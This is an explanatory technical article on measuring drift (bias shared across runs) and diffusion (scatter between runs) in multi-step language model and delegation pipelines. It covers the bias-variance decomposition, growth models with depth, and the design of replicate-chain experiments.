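# Measuring drift and diffusion separately in multi-step language model pipelines

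## What are drift and diffusion in a chain of model calls, and why measure them apart?

Many systems built on large language models work as a chain, a series of model calls in which each call receives the previous call's output. For example, one call summarises a document and another translates the summary, or an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop until it finishes a task) hands part of its job to another agent in writing. Text can move away from the original in two ways as it passes through a chain. If somebody runs the same chain many times from the same input, all the runs may move in the same direction, which is drift. Or the runs may scatter, so that they differ from one another as much as from the original, which is diffusion. The terms come from physics, where a cloud of smoke drifts with the wind and diffuses around its own centre.

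### An instruction that passes through two agents

In Claude Code, for example, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, the agent that talks to the user can start subagents. According to the tool's manual page, *Create custom subagents*, each subagent normally begins with a fresh context window (the text a model can use when it answers). This window does not include the user's conversation or the files that the main agent has already read, so the subagent works from a message that the main agent writes for it. Since June 2026, subagents have also been able to start subagents of their own. The release notes, *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026*, give a limit of five levels, but the manual now gives a default of three below the main conversation.

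Suppose a user asks for a report on the chip shortage that covers ten suppliers and leaves out newspaper commentary. The main agent tells a subagent to research the shortage and look at ten or more suppliers. That subagent splits the job and tells a second subagent to compile a thorough list of suppliers. The second subagent doesn't see the user's request. The main agent left out the ban on commentary at the first handoff, and the request for "ten" suppliers became "ten or more" and then "thorough".

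A written instruction from one agent to the next is a brief, and the whole arrangement is a delegation chain. Depth, written k, is the number of model calls or handoffs since the original input. The last agent in the example works at k = 2 if we count handoffs.

Briefs do go wrong in practice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers also note that their agents behave differently from run to run, even with identical prompts. So we can't tell from one bad run whether the next would go wrong in the same way, in a different way, or not at all.

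### Mean displacement and spread

Measuring drift and diffusion separately requires running the pipeline N times from the same starting input and comparing the runs at the same depth. These independent runs are called replicate chains.

The comparison requires a position for each output. Sometimes a simple count is enough, such as the number of suppliers requested in a brief. For a whole text, the usual choice is an embedding, a vector that a separate model assigns to the text and whose entries serve as the coordinates of a point. Texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, represents each message in a set of repeated dialogues as a point in 384 dimensions and reports, among other measures, how far the endpoints of the runs lie from their common centre.

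Write x₀ for the starting point, xᵢ for the position of chain i at a given depth, and m for the mean of the N positions. Three quantities follow:

- The mean displacement is m − x₀, the arrow from the start to the centre of the cloud. Its squared length is the squared bias, **B²**, and it measures drift.
- The spread, **V**, is the average squared distance of the chains from m. It measures diffusion.
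- The mean squared displacement is the average squared distance of the chains from x₀.

The mean squared displacement always equals B² + V. The proof takes two lines. For each chain,

‖xᵢ − x₀‖² = ‖xᵢ − m‖² + 2(xᵢ − m)·(m − x₀) + ‖m − x₀‖².

Now average over the chains: the middle term vanishes, because the deviations xᵢ − m add up to zero, and V + B² remains.

Statisticians use the same identity to split mean squared error into squared bias and variance. It holds in any number of dimensions and for any set of points, provided that V divides by N rather than by N − 1, as many statistics packages do. It requires squared straight-line distances, because unsquared distances do not add up in this way.

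For example, suppose that five replicate chains start from the request for ten suppliers, and that their final briefs specify 12, 14, 14, 14 and 16. The displacements are 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6, with a mean of 4, so B² = 16. The deviations from that mean are −2, 0, 0, 0 and 2, so V = (4 + 4)/5 = 1.6. The average squared displacement, calculated directly, is (4 + 16 + 16 + 16 + 36)/5 = 17.6, which equals B² + V = 16 + 1.6.

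### Why average distance cannot tell them apart

A different pipeline might produce final briefs with requests for 4, 6, 12, 14 and 14 suppliers. The displacements are −6, −4, 2, 4 and 4, which add up to zero.

| Pipeline | Suppliers in the final briefs | Average distance from ten | Mean squared displacement | B² | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 12, 14, 14, 14, 16 | 4 | 17.6 | 16 | 1.6 |
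| Scattered | 4, 6, 12, 14, 14 | 4 | 17.6 | 0 | 17.6 |

Both pipelines have one chain at distance 2, three at distance 4 and one at distance 6, so the average, the median, the worst case and any other statistic computed from the distances alone are the same for both. The pipelines differ only in the directions their chains moved, which the distances don't record.

Several published measurements are distances of this sort. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a judge compares the advertising copy at the end of a chain of agents with the report at its start and gives each run a score from 1 to 10. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) studies repeated editing of a document rather than handing on a brief, and reports that even the frontier models in its test degraded documents by 25% on average over 20 interactions. That average could result from every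 run damaging the same passages or from each run damaging different ones.

A single chain is less informative still. With N = 1 the mean is the chain itself, so V comes out as zero and B² absorbs the whole distance: every accident looks like drift. A lone brief that asks for fourteen suppliers could have come from either row of the table. Watching that one chain for longer does not settle the matter, since a series of purely random steps also tends to end up away from its start. And each step begins where the last one stopped, so the steps of one chain are no substitute for repeats of the whole run. (Both parts can grow with depth, at different rates, but seeing that also takes many chains.)

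### What repetition can and cannot repair

Running an unreliable pipeline several times and averaging the results reduces only V. If the runs are independent, the average of n of them has an expected squared distance of B² + V/n from the starting point. If the two rows of the table are typical of their pipelines, averaging five runs reduces this distance from 17.6 to 3.5 for the scattered pipeline, but only to 16.3 for the shifted one. With a hundred runs, the figures are about 0.2 and 16.0. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for averages of a model's answers to science questions, with variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias staying the same.

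Repeating runs has limits even when scatter is the only problem. Nobody can average five paragraphs of prose, so with briefs people usually vote over the finished results or have a judge select one. A vote can give a different answer from an average. In the scattered row, the mean is exactly ten, but a vote would have chosen fourteen, the most common answer. Repetition also helps little when a run sends an email or deletes a file, because the next run cannot start from the same state.

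In some tasks, repeated runs nearly always share their errors. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where language models stand in for individual voters, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not detectably reduce the error for the worst-represented group.

Competition mathematics is a milder case. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) treats N attempts as equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 votes, and by the same formula no number of attempts is equivalent to more than about 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly finds that when errors are correlated, the variance of the vote share levels off above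 zero as the number of agents grows.

Repeated runs can be independent on any one question and still be correlated when many questions are pooled. The correlation reflects the same effect as B²: the model leans the wrong way on some questions and the right way on others, and all runs on the same question share that lean.

A shift shared by all the runs goes away only if the instruction, the model or the check on the output changes, because the runs have these in common.

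The natural first step is to make the instruction clearer. In response to the chip-shortage mix-up, Anthropic's engineers taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. It can also help to pass instructions on without rewriting them. Claude Code loads a project's standing instruction file directly into most subagents, so they don't depend on the lead agent to paraphrase its rules accurately.

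Some evidence favours keeping the original available. In one long task from *Harness as a Language* (2026), agents that had to copy their own prompt into each new subagent's prompt lost two instructions after dozens of delegations. An agent in another system, which passed the full history along as a variable, still found what it needed at recursion depth 70. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), chains of eight agents that each inherited only a 300-character note learned less about a small simulated world than one agent with its whole history did, across all six models. The paper recommends rewriting a summary of unfinished work from the record each time, not from the previous summary. Neither comparison separates losses shared across runs from those specific to each run, so calling the loss drift would be a guess.

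Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, tracked a mean shift from agent to agent. Three agents in turn judged whether a Taiwanese official should lose office in a recall vote, each with the full official evidence. Ten slanted comments, shown only to the first agent, shifted its stance by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. By the third agent, the shift had fallen to 0.078, probably because each agent partly returned to its own view of the evidence. The chains were short, though, and the experiment used a single seed, so it gives little evidence of how much results vary between repeated runs.

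Changing the model helps only if the new one doesn't err in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' errors correlate, and more strongly among accurate models and models from the same developer. A legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), shows how this weakens a majority vote. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

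An outside check has the same weakness when the checker is another language model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from one provider. This seems to conflict with the developer effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, possibly because the tasks differ (preference judgments in the first, mostly multiple-choice questions in the second). Either way, a change of provider is poor evidence that a shift has gone. Rerunning the replicate chains and checking B² gives better evidence.

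Mistaking diffusion for drift also wastes effort. Someone who rewrites the brief to counter one bad run from the scattered pipeline is correcting for chance, and may introduce a shift where there was none.

### Other meanings of "drift"

Readers who go on to the literature will find the word used in at least three ways.

The word "drift" often covers both drift and diffusion. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as "an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time". In the study's *Technical Report* (2025), a simulated stock trader drifts through action when it buys shares that serve the wrong goal, and through inaction when it fails to sell shares it no longer needs. Such a score rises whether all runs abandon the goal in the same way or each run does so in a different way. "Semantic drift" is usually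 just as broad. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term for the judge's score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for a formula and assumes, for illustration, that each handoff preserves the user's intent with probability 0.97, so a ten-agent chain loses about 26% of it.

Hsu and colleagues use "drift" to mean a signed shift from a model's own baseline, and they average this shift over cases. This average is similar to the mean displacement defined above.

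In population genetics, "drift" has the opposite meaning. Genetic drift is the change in how common a gene variant is due to chance alone, and the systematic force is called selection. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) applies these terms to language models. Its agents play a naming game, in which pairs exchange labels for an object until the group agrees on one. The winning label varied from run to run with 8 agents, but with 800 a weak preference for one label consistently decided the outcome. Tanaka calls the first regime drift and the second selection, so "memetic drift" in that work corresponds to diffusion here, and "selection" to drift. The paper also uses the symbol V, but for disagreement among agents within one population, whereas the V defined above compares separate runs.

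## How do drift and diffusion grow with depth, and when does one overtake the other?

In a chain where every step adds the same small push and some fresh noise, the spread V is at first larger than the squared bias B², but B² later overtakes it because the pushes add up in full while the noise partly cancels. The depth beyond which B² exceeds V is the crossover depth, k*.

Some chains never reach a crossover between drift and diffusion. A chain may keep moving in a direction set by chance, move towards a preferred kind of text and stay there, or alternate between two versions. Each pattern changes how B² and V grow, and a few lines of algebra give the size of the change.

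The formulas model averages over very many chains. Much of the evidence for this kind of movement comes from studies of crawling cells, fossils and worn machine parts. Researchers have fitted similar curves to language models for rewriting and conversation, but not for delegation.

### A constant push with independent noise

Suppose that each step adds two things to a chain's position. One is a fixed vector of length m, the same for every chain. The other is a random vector that averages zero, has a mean squared length of s², and is independent from step to step and from chain to chain. (From here on, m is the length of the mean step and not the mean position.)

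After k steps the fixed parts form a vector of length km, so

B² = k²m².

The squared length of the summed random parts consists of k squared lengths, each s² on average, and the products between different steps. Independent steps point neither towards nor away from each other on average, so the products average zero, and

V = ks².

*Analytical results on the Beauchemin model of lymphocyte migration* (Textor, Sinn and de Boer, 2013) proves the same two laws for immune cells, first in one dimension and then in any number. For an embedding with hundreds of coordinates, s² is the sum of the coordinates' variances for one step.

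B² and V are equal when k²m² = ks², which gives

k* = s²/m².

With m = 0.02 and s = 0.08, the typical random step is four times as large as the drift per step, and the crossover depth is k* = 0.0064/0.0004 = 16. At depth 1, V is sixteen times B². At depth 16, both are 0.1024, and at depth 64, B² is four times V.

Even after the crossover, some chains can still be on the opposite side of the starting point from the drift. If the positions lie along one line and follow a normal distribution, the mean displacement at k* is exactly one standard deviation, so about 16% of chains are on that side. Palaeontologists have the same problem with fossil series, which they often model with a mean step and a step variance. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) simulated such series over 1,000 steps. With a mean step of 0.1 and a step variance of 0.1,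 the crossover falls at step 10, and the series were nearly straight lines. Raising the variance to 10 moves the crossover to step 1,000, and Ergon shows two series from this setting that both look directional but run in opposite directions.

In cell biology, k* is called the "directionality time". *Describing Directional Cell Migration with a Characteristic Directionality Time* (Loosley, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the time above which a cell's movement looks directed. For a constant push with independent noise, it equals s²/m². The paper estimates it from the slope of mean squared displacement against time on log-log axes. The slope is 1 while noise dominates, 3/2 at the crossover, and approaches 2 as the push takes over. For white blood cells moving towards a chemical signal, the estimate was about 11 seconds on one surface and 21 on another.

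The method is attractive because it requires only distances, though distances at a single depth aren't enough. It separates drift from diffusion by how squared distances grow over many depths, provided that the model of that growth is right. If each chain keeps its own direction, the method gives a badly wrong answer.

A constant push also cannot last forever. Many embedding models produce vectors of length one, and the squared distance between two such vectors is at most 4. With the numbers above, B² + V would exceed 4 after depth 92, so the push or the noise must change before then.

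Linear growth also appears in work on tool use, but with a different meaning. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) score the distortion of each answer in a series of T tool calls between 0 and 1, and add up the scores. They prove that the sum stays within a margin of order √T around its expected value, and in their tests with three small models it grew roughly linearly. The margin grows like the square root of V in the model above, and for a similar reason. One answer has little influence on distant ones, so deviations partly cancel.

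The sum, however, measures accumulated error, not displacement. It still includes an early error after a later call has corrected the answer, just as a car's mileage includes both legs of a round trip. The sum would also grow in a straight line if every call had the same moderate error and there was no movement. The proof assumes that the influence of past answers dies away, and no score can exceed 1, so the absence of exponential growth in the sum is not evidence about displacement in a delegation chain.

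### Chains that keep their own direction

For briefs, it is a strong assumption that the noise at each handoff is independent. In the chip-shortage example, an agent in one run might read the request as a search for as many suppliers as possible, while an agent in another run might read it as a search for the most important ones. If each later agent elaborates on the reading it inherits, the task widens at every handoff in the first run and narrows at every handoff in the second. Both readings arose by chance, but each affects every later step in its run.

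To model this, give each chain its own constant push on top of the shared one. These private pushes average zero over the chains and have a mean squared length of t². After k steps a private push has moved its chain k times its length, so

V = ks² + k²t².

B² is still k²m², because the private pushes cancel in the mean. Setting the two equal and dividing by k gives km² = s² + kt², and therefore

k* = s²/(m² − t²).

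With t² = 0.0002 and the earlier values of m and s, k* doubles to 32.

| Depth k | B² | V, independent noise only | V, with private pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0064 | 0.0066 |
| 4 | 0.0064 | 0.0256 | 0.0288 |
| 16 | 0.1024 | 0.1024 | 0.1536 |
| 32 | 0.4096 | 0.2048 | 0.4096 |
| 64 | 1.6384 | 0.4096 | 1.2288 |

If t² is at least m², there is no crossover at any depth. Even when there is one, the shared push never dominates as completely as it does with independent noise, because the ratio B²/V approaches m²/t², which is 2 in this example, instead of growing without limit.

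A chance event matters much less if its effect doesn't grow. If the first agent picks a different format and later agents keep it, each chain starts from a different place but takes no extra steps in that direction. This adds a constant to V rather than a term that grows as k².

Engineers who predict when machine parts will wear out have long had to account for drift that differs from part to part. The model in *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) gives each unit its own starting performance and rate of wear, because manufacturing is imperfect, and adds random fluctuation over time. Loosley and colleagues find the same effect in cells, where differences in speed add a variance that grows as the square of time. They correct for this variance before estimating the directionality time.

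Without that correction, estimates from distances alone put the crossover too early. With private pushes, the mean squared displacement is ks² + k²(m² + t²), and its slope on logarithmic axes reaches 3/2, which marks the apparent crossover, at depth s²/(m² + t²). In the example, the private pushes delay the true crossover from depth 16 to 32 but lower the apparent one to 10.7.

Spread that grows as k² does not prove shared bias, because the mean squared displacement also eventually grows as k² when there is no shared bias (m = 0) but t² is above zero.

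The private directions can also emerge later. *Diffusive-to-Ballistic transition in a Persistent Random Walk* (2026) describes walkers that reverse direction less often over time. Their mean squared displacement grows linearly at first and quadratically later. If half of them start out moving left and half right, their mean position stays at the starting point, so the quadratic growth is entirely spread. A delegation chain could behave similarly if early agents still revise the task and later ones only carry out what they inherit.

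A growth rate between linear and quadratic isn't enough to identify drift either. According to *Active Brownian Particles* (2012), a review of self-propelled particles, averaging over particles that are not identical can produce such rates. In *Apparent superballistic dynamics in one-dimensional random walks with biased detachment*, Korosec, Sivak and Forde (2020) studied walkers that leave the sample early, with a chance that depends on their position. The mean squared displacement could grow faster than k², even though the walkers stepped left and right with equal probability. The same could happen with language-model chains if those that stay close to the original request finish early and only the others reach the greater depths.

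### A pull towards an attractor

A model that rewrites a text may move it towards a certain length or tone, then change it little once it gets there. Drift is then strong when the text is far from that state and weak when it is near. The state is an attractor if chains move towards it from many different starting points.

Let the attractor lie at distance D from the start. At each step a chain keeps a fraction r of its remaining distance, with r between 0 and 1, and independent noise with mean squared length s² is added as before. After k steps the centre of the cloud still has rᵏD to go. It has covered D(1 − rᵏ), so

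B² = D²(1 − rᵏ)².

The pull also acts on the scatter. Every deviation from the mean shrinks by the factor r at each step, and its square by r², before new noise arrives:

V(k + 1) = r²V(k) + s².

All chains start at the same point, so V(0) = 0 and

V = s²(1 + r² + r⁴ + … + r²ᵏ⁻²) = s²(1 − r²ᵏ)/(1 − r²).

Since 1 − r²ᵏ = (1 − rᵏ)(1 + rᵏ), one factor cancels in the ratio:

B²/V = R(1 − rᵏ)/(1 + rᵏ), where R = D²(1 − r²)/s².

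The fraction after R rises from 0 towards 1 as the chain gets deeper, so the ratio approaches R from below. A crossover therefore exists only if R exceeds 1. Its depth is

k* = ln[(R + 1)/(R − 1)] / ln(1/r).

The squared bias B² settles at D² and the variance V settles at s²/(1 − r²). R is the first limit divided by the second, so B² ends up larger than V only if the attractor is further away than the typical spread around it.

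With r = 0.9 and s² = 0.0064, drift eventually overtakes diffusion only if D² is above about 0.034. If D² = 0.2, R is about 5.9 and k* is about 3.2, so drift first exceeds diffusion at depth 4. If D² = 0.03, R is 0.89, so drift never overtakes diffusion.

Both calculations use the same pipeline and differ only in the starting text, which is further from the attractor in one than in the other. A crossover depth measured on one input therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another. In a varied set, some inputs may have an early crossover and others none.

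Results from shallow chains can also wrongly suggest that a crossover is coming. For D² = 0.03, the ratio B²/V at depth 1 is 0.047. Someone who assumed a constant push would extend this in a straight line and expect the ratio to reach 1, the crossover point, at about depth 21. At depth 10 the line predicts a ratio of 0.47 and the true value is 0.43, a difference that few experiments could detect. At depth 21 the true ratio is only 0.71, and it never exceeds 0.89 at any depth.

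Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, describe attractors with a closely related formula. They passed texts along chains of 50 model calls and fitted a straight line to predict a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the original. If the line has intercept I and slope b, the attractor lies at I/(1 − b), and they call 1 − b its strength.

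Their slope b covers the whole block of 50 calls, so if the pull is the same at every step, b corresponds to r⁵⁰, not r. For example, a slope of 0.5 would mean r ≈ 0.986, a very gentle pull per step, while r = 0.9 would give a slope of only 0.005 and a strength close to 1. Using their strength as 1 − r in the formulas above would greatly overstate the pull at each step.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, estimate the pull from one turn to the next in conversations rather than chains of handoffs. They measure the divergence between the word probabilities of a test model and a reference model. They then regress the change in divergence at each turn on its current level, and interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force. In the notation above, r = 1 + b.

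Two of the three slopes for conversations without reminders are close to −1 (−0.957 for GPT-4.1 and −1.049 for Llama 3.1 70B), which puts r near zero. But this regression also gives a slope of −1 for a quantity that fluctuates at random around a fixed level, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. The fits therefore support the claim that divergence stays bounded more clearly than the claim that it gradually returns to a fixed level. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope is −2.444, and a linear process with that slope would overshoot further at every turn. The conversations in this test had only eight turns, so that value probably reflects noise. None of these fits separates B² from V, because the divergence is a single number without a direction.

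The same formula for the ratio holds when r is above 1 and the push is away from a point, because the two negative signs cancel. B² and V then both grow exponentially, but B²/V still levels off, at D²(r² − 1)/s². Runaway growth doesn't by itself make errors more systematic, because it amplifies an early random deviation just as fast as the shared one.

In all these models the noise leaves the mean alone. That stops being true when the push changes with position in a curved way. Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, offers a theoretical example, without data, for the severity x of harmful content during a model's reasoning. The average push is

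αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ,

where α stands for self-reinforcement, β for the effect of safety training and γ for a constant source of bias. Because the formula contains −(α + β)x², a group of chains with spread V has an average push that is lower by (α + β)V than the push at its mean position. More noise would then change B² as well as V, and the two could no longer be treated as separate dials.

The formula doesn't support Carson's main claim, that severity corrects itself when β is larger than α and runs away when α is larger. With γ = 0 and positive α and β, x drifts up when it is below α/(α + β) and down when it is above, regardless of whether α or β is larger. So this model too has a single attractor, whose position moves smoothly as the parameters change.

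### Alternation between two states

Some chains settle into a cycle rather than a fixed point. If agents alternately expand and condense a brief, the text may be long at odd depths and short at even ones. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a two-step cycle when models repeatedly paraphrased their own output.

Suppose the mean displacement settles into an alternating pattern, with vector **a** at odd depths and **b** at even depths. Then B² alternates between ‖**a**‖² and ‖**b**‖². If both vectors point the same way, with lengths 0.3 and 0.1, these values are 0.09 and 0.01. With a constant V of 0.02, B² is larger than V at every odd depth and smaller at every even depth, so there is no single crossover depth k*. Describing such a chain properly requires separate curves for odd and even depths.

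An experimenter who measures at depths 2, 4, 8 and 16 can easily miss the alternation between odd and even depths. All four depths are even, so the chain appears to have settled at 0.01.

The example assumes that all chains alternate in step. If half of them are in one state while the other half are in the other, the mean lies midway, at 0.2, and B² is 0.04 at every depth. The distance between the groups now counts as spread and adds ‖**a** − **b**‖²/4 = 0.01 to V, raising it to 0.03. Both curves are flat, even though each chain alternates as strongly as before. More generally, when a fraction p of the chains is in the first state, the distance between the groups adds p(1 − p)‖**a** − **b**‖² to V.

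Wang and colleagues passed on the most probable of ten candidates at each round, which leaves less room for chance than ordinary sampling, and they looked for the cycle within each chain. This analysis doesn't show whether independent replicates of a chain would stay at the same point in the cycle. Testing that would require comparing the replicates with each other at the same depth.

### Why a late crossover is not a mark of quality

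The crossover depth k* depends only on the ratio of spread to bias. A larger k* means that errors stay mostly random for longer, but they may still be larger. A chain with m = 0.04 and s = 0.16 has the same crossover as one with m = 0.02 and s = 0.08, but four times the mean squared displacement at every depth. Doubling s alone in either chain moves the crossover from 16 to 64 and makes the output worse at every depth.

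Averaging makes the point from the other side. The mean of E independent chains keeps the full B² but only V/E of the spread, so its expected squared error is lower than that of a single chain. For a constant push with independent noise, the new crossover is where k²m² = ks²/E, so it moves to

s²/(Em²) = k*/E.

With E = 4, the crossover in the first example moves from depth 16 to depth 4. At depth 16 the squared error falls from 0.205 to 0.128. The averaged output is more accurate at every depth, and a larger share of its remaining error is bias.

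Averaging chains can create a crossover where single chains have none. For averages of E chains with private pushes, the crossover depth is s²/(Em² − t²), so a crossover exists when E exceeds t²/m². With t² = 0.0006, single chains never reach one, but averages of two chains reach it at depth 32. For an attractor, averaging E chains changes R to ER. The starting text with D² = 0.03 had R = 0.89 and no crossover, but averaging pairs of chains raises R to 1.78, and bias overtakes spread at about depth 12.

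Reports of a crossover depth therefore have to include the number of chains averaged and the sizes of B² and V. On its own, the crossover depth indicates which kind of error is larger, and so whether to put effort into more runs or a better instruction, but not how large the error is.

### What each pattern looks like in data

The ratio B²/V levels off both for chains with private pushes and for chains near an attractor, but V distinguishes them because it keeps growing with private pushes and levels off near an attractor.

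| Pattern | B² with depth | V with depth | B²/V with depth | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push, independent noise | Grows as k² | Grows as k, so V/k is constant | Rises in a straight line | At s²/m², if m is above zero |
| Each chain also keeps its own direction | Grows as k² | Grows as k at first and as k² later, so V/k rises | Levels off at m²/t² | At s²/(m² − t²), only if t² is below m² |
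| Pull towards an attractor | Levels off at D² | Levels off at s²/(1 − r²) | Levels off at R | Only if R exceeds 1 |
| Alternation, chains in step | Jumps between two values | Steady in the simplest case | Zigzags | May reverse at every step |
| Alternation, chains evenly out of step | Flat | Flat, and higher by ‖**a** − **b**‖²/4 | Flat | None once the rhythm has set in |

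## How should an experiment with many parallel chains be designed?

Telling these patterns apart requires separate estimates of B² and V at many depths, from chains that did not influence one another. For delegation, the experiment also needs to record both the text of every brief at each depth and the result when an agent carries it out, because a heavily reworded brief can still lead to the same work.

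Published experiments cover parts of this design. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) comes closest. They passed one 195-word news article through 100 independent chains of 100 handoffs each. Every handoff was a fresh call to the same model with the same instruction, and they kept every text. But they asked for a version for human readers only after the last handoff, so the study shows how well the message served a reader at depth 100 but not at earlier depths, such as 3.

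### The protocol

1. Choose tasks with results that a program can check, such as code with hidden tests or a list of suppliers with a known answer. Use mock versions of any tools that send messages or delete files, so that one run can't affect the next.
2. Fix the handoff instruction, the exact model version, the temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is) and the tools before the first run.
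3. Start N chains per task from the same instruction. Each agent gets a fresh context and its own workspace, and sees only the previous brief.
4. Tell each agent to write a brief for the next one and not to do the work itself. Store every brief.
5. At each depth, give a copy of the brief to an executor, an agent that does the work and sends nothing back to the chain. Give the original instruction to executors too, as depth 0.
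6. Grade the results without showing the grader the depth or the chain.

Using a separate executor allows one chain to provide results at every depth. If the last agent in each chain did the work, as in real delegation, each depth would need its own chain. Covering depths 1 to 12 would then take 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 handoffs per replicate instead of 12. The drawback is that an omission at depth 2 affects every later brief in the same chain, so results from 12 depths of one chain are not 12 independent observations.

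Grading at every depth also shows where a loss happens. *EAIR* (2026), which tests teams of agents on company workflows, used a judge to grade the documents at eight successive handoffs. At the first handoff, 137 of 146 summaries dropped the manager's expression of doubt, while changes of scope stayed at or below 3.3% throughout. Scoring only the final text, as *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* does, can't distinguish an early loss from a gradual one.

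While the chains run, the log must record which brief each new brief came from. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that different assignments of actions to delegations can produce identical ordinary logs. In their example, two interleaved delegations produce six actions in file storage, chat and a wiki, and the log is equally consistent with dividing the actions by trace or by tool. A session number is not enough, because a retry can give one delegation several sessions. Each brief therefore needs a chain number, a depth and the identifier of its parent brief.

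Some chains will end early, for instance because an agent does the work instead of delegating it. Experimenters should keep these chains in the data and report how many remain at each depth. Replacing them with new ones would leave only complete chains, which may have moved less, or in a different direction, than those that ended early.

### Repeats at four levels

Chains are nested within tasks, executions within briefs, and gradings within executions. Every level adds random variation, and if a level has no repeats, its variation cannot be separated from another level's.

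Running more chains on one task cannot show whether the result holds for other tasks. Ghafouri and Ferrara's 100 chains show precisely what happens to their news article, but other articles may behave differently. Even with twenty tasks, the 30 chains on each task share that task's peculiarities. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a study of how restrictions weaken in handoffs, therefore calculates its uncertainty intervals by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs.

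An experiment has to compare chains only with others from the same task. Perez and colleagues ran five chains from each of 20 texts and plotted the properties of all 100 together. For two Llama 3 models, the positivity of the texts settled into two clusters. The pooled plot can't show whether some texts always became cheerful and others always gloomy, which would be drift in a direction that depends on the text, or whether chains from the same text split at random, which would be diffusion.

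Executing each brief only once creates a similar confusion. Suppose that 30 briefs at depth 6 are each executed once and 15 pass the tests. Half the briefs may be good and half bad, in which case the handoffs caused the difference. Or every brief may pass half the time, in which case the executor caused it. A second execution distinguishes the two cases, because the results for each brief always agree in the first case and agree only half the time in the second. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks with language models as judges, likewise notes that the noise floor cannot be calculated from a single run, and uses three runs.

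Automatic tests usually need only one grading. A language model judge needs more, but repeating the same prompt may add no information. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. The resulting reliability was 1.000, but a bad judge would have received the same value. The main study instead varied the wording of the scoring instruction. Three wordings gave a usable but rough estimate of reliability. In 200 simulated studies, the middle 90% of reliability values ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

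Adding chains doesn't reduce the error from a judge's systematic preference. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that when a judge favours one system, only extra judges reduce the resulting error, and extra test questions don't. In a chain experiment, a judge that scores polished prose higher might favour the results of deep briefs in every replicate, which would look like drift.

Choices that stay the same throughout an experiment, such as the model and the scoring method, also influence its result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this influence shrinks only when researchers average over designs with different choices. Without that averaging, the result applies only to the model and scoring method used.

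### Chains that share a beginning

If 30 chains all continue from one chain's brief at depth 3, they share everything that happened by chance in the first three steps. This does save calls, since chains of depth 12 then take 273 handoffs per task instead of 360.

In the example of a constant push with independent noise, m = 0.02 and s = 0.08 give true values of B² = 0.0576 and V = 0.0768 at depth 12, so diffusion still exceeds drift. The first three steps contribute 3 × 0.0064 = 0.0192 of V. In the forked design, all chains share these steps, so on average their contribution moves from V to B². With many forks, the experiment would give B² = 0.0768 and V = 0.0576. Drift would appear to have overtaken diffusion by depth 12, although the true crossover is at depth 16.

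Five separate beginnings with six forks each are better, but in the same model, the mean of these 30 chains at depth 12 is still about as uncertain as the mean of 13 independent chains.

Chains can also share a beginning by accident. If a main agent starts ten subagents in one session, all ten depend on how that agent understood the request, so they are branches of a single chain. Chains that read and write the same memory file can influence one another at any depth.

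### Branching to locate the source of the spread

Once the independent chains have shown spread, the experimenter can use forks to find which handoff created it. The experimenter takes the stored briefs at some depth j from several chains, runs perhaps 20 continuations of each to depth 12, and averages the spread among continuations of the same brief. This average falls as j increases, because fewer random steps remain. The drop from one fork depth to the next is the part of the final spread that the handoff between them created.

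With independent noise in the example above, every handoff contributes the same 0.0064. Now suppose that the first agent's reading of the request also gives each chain a private direction that it keeps, with t² = 0.0002 as before. The first handoff then contributes 0.0064 + 144 × 0.0002 = 0.0352 to the spread at depth 12, over five times as much as any later one. Clarifying the user's instruction would help more than clarifying any later brief.

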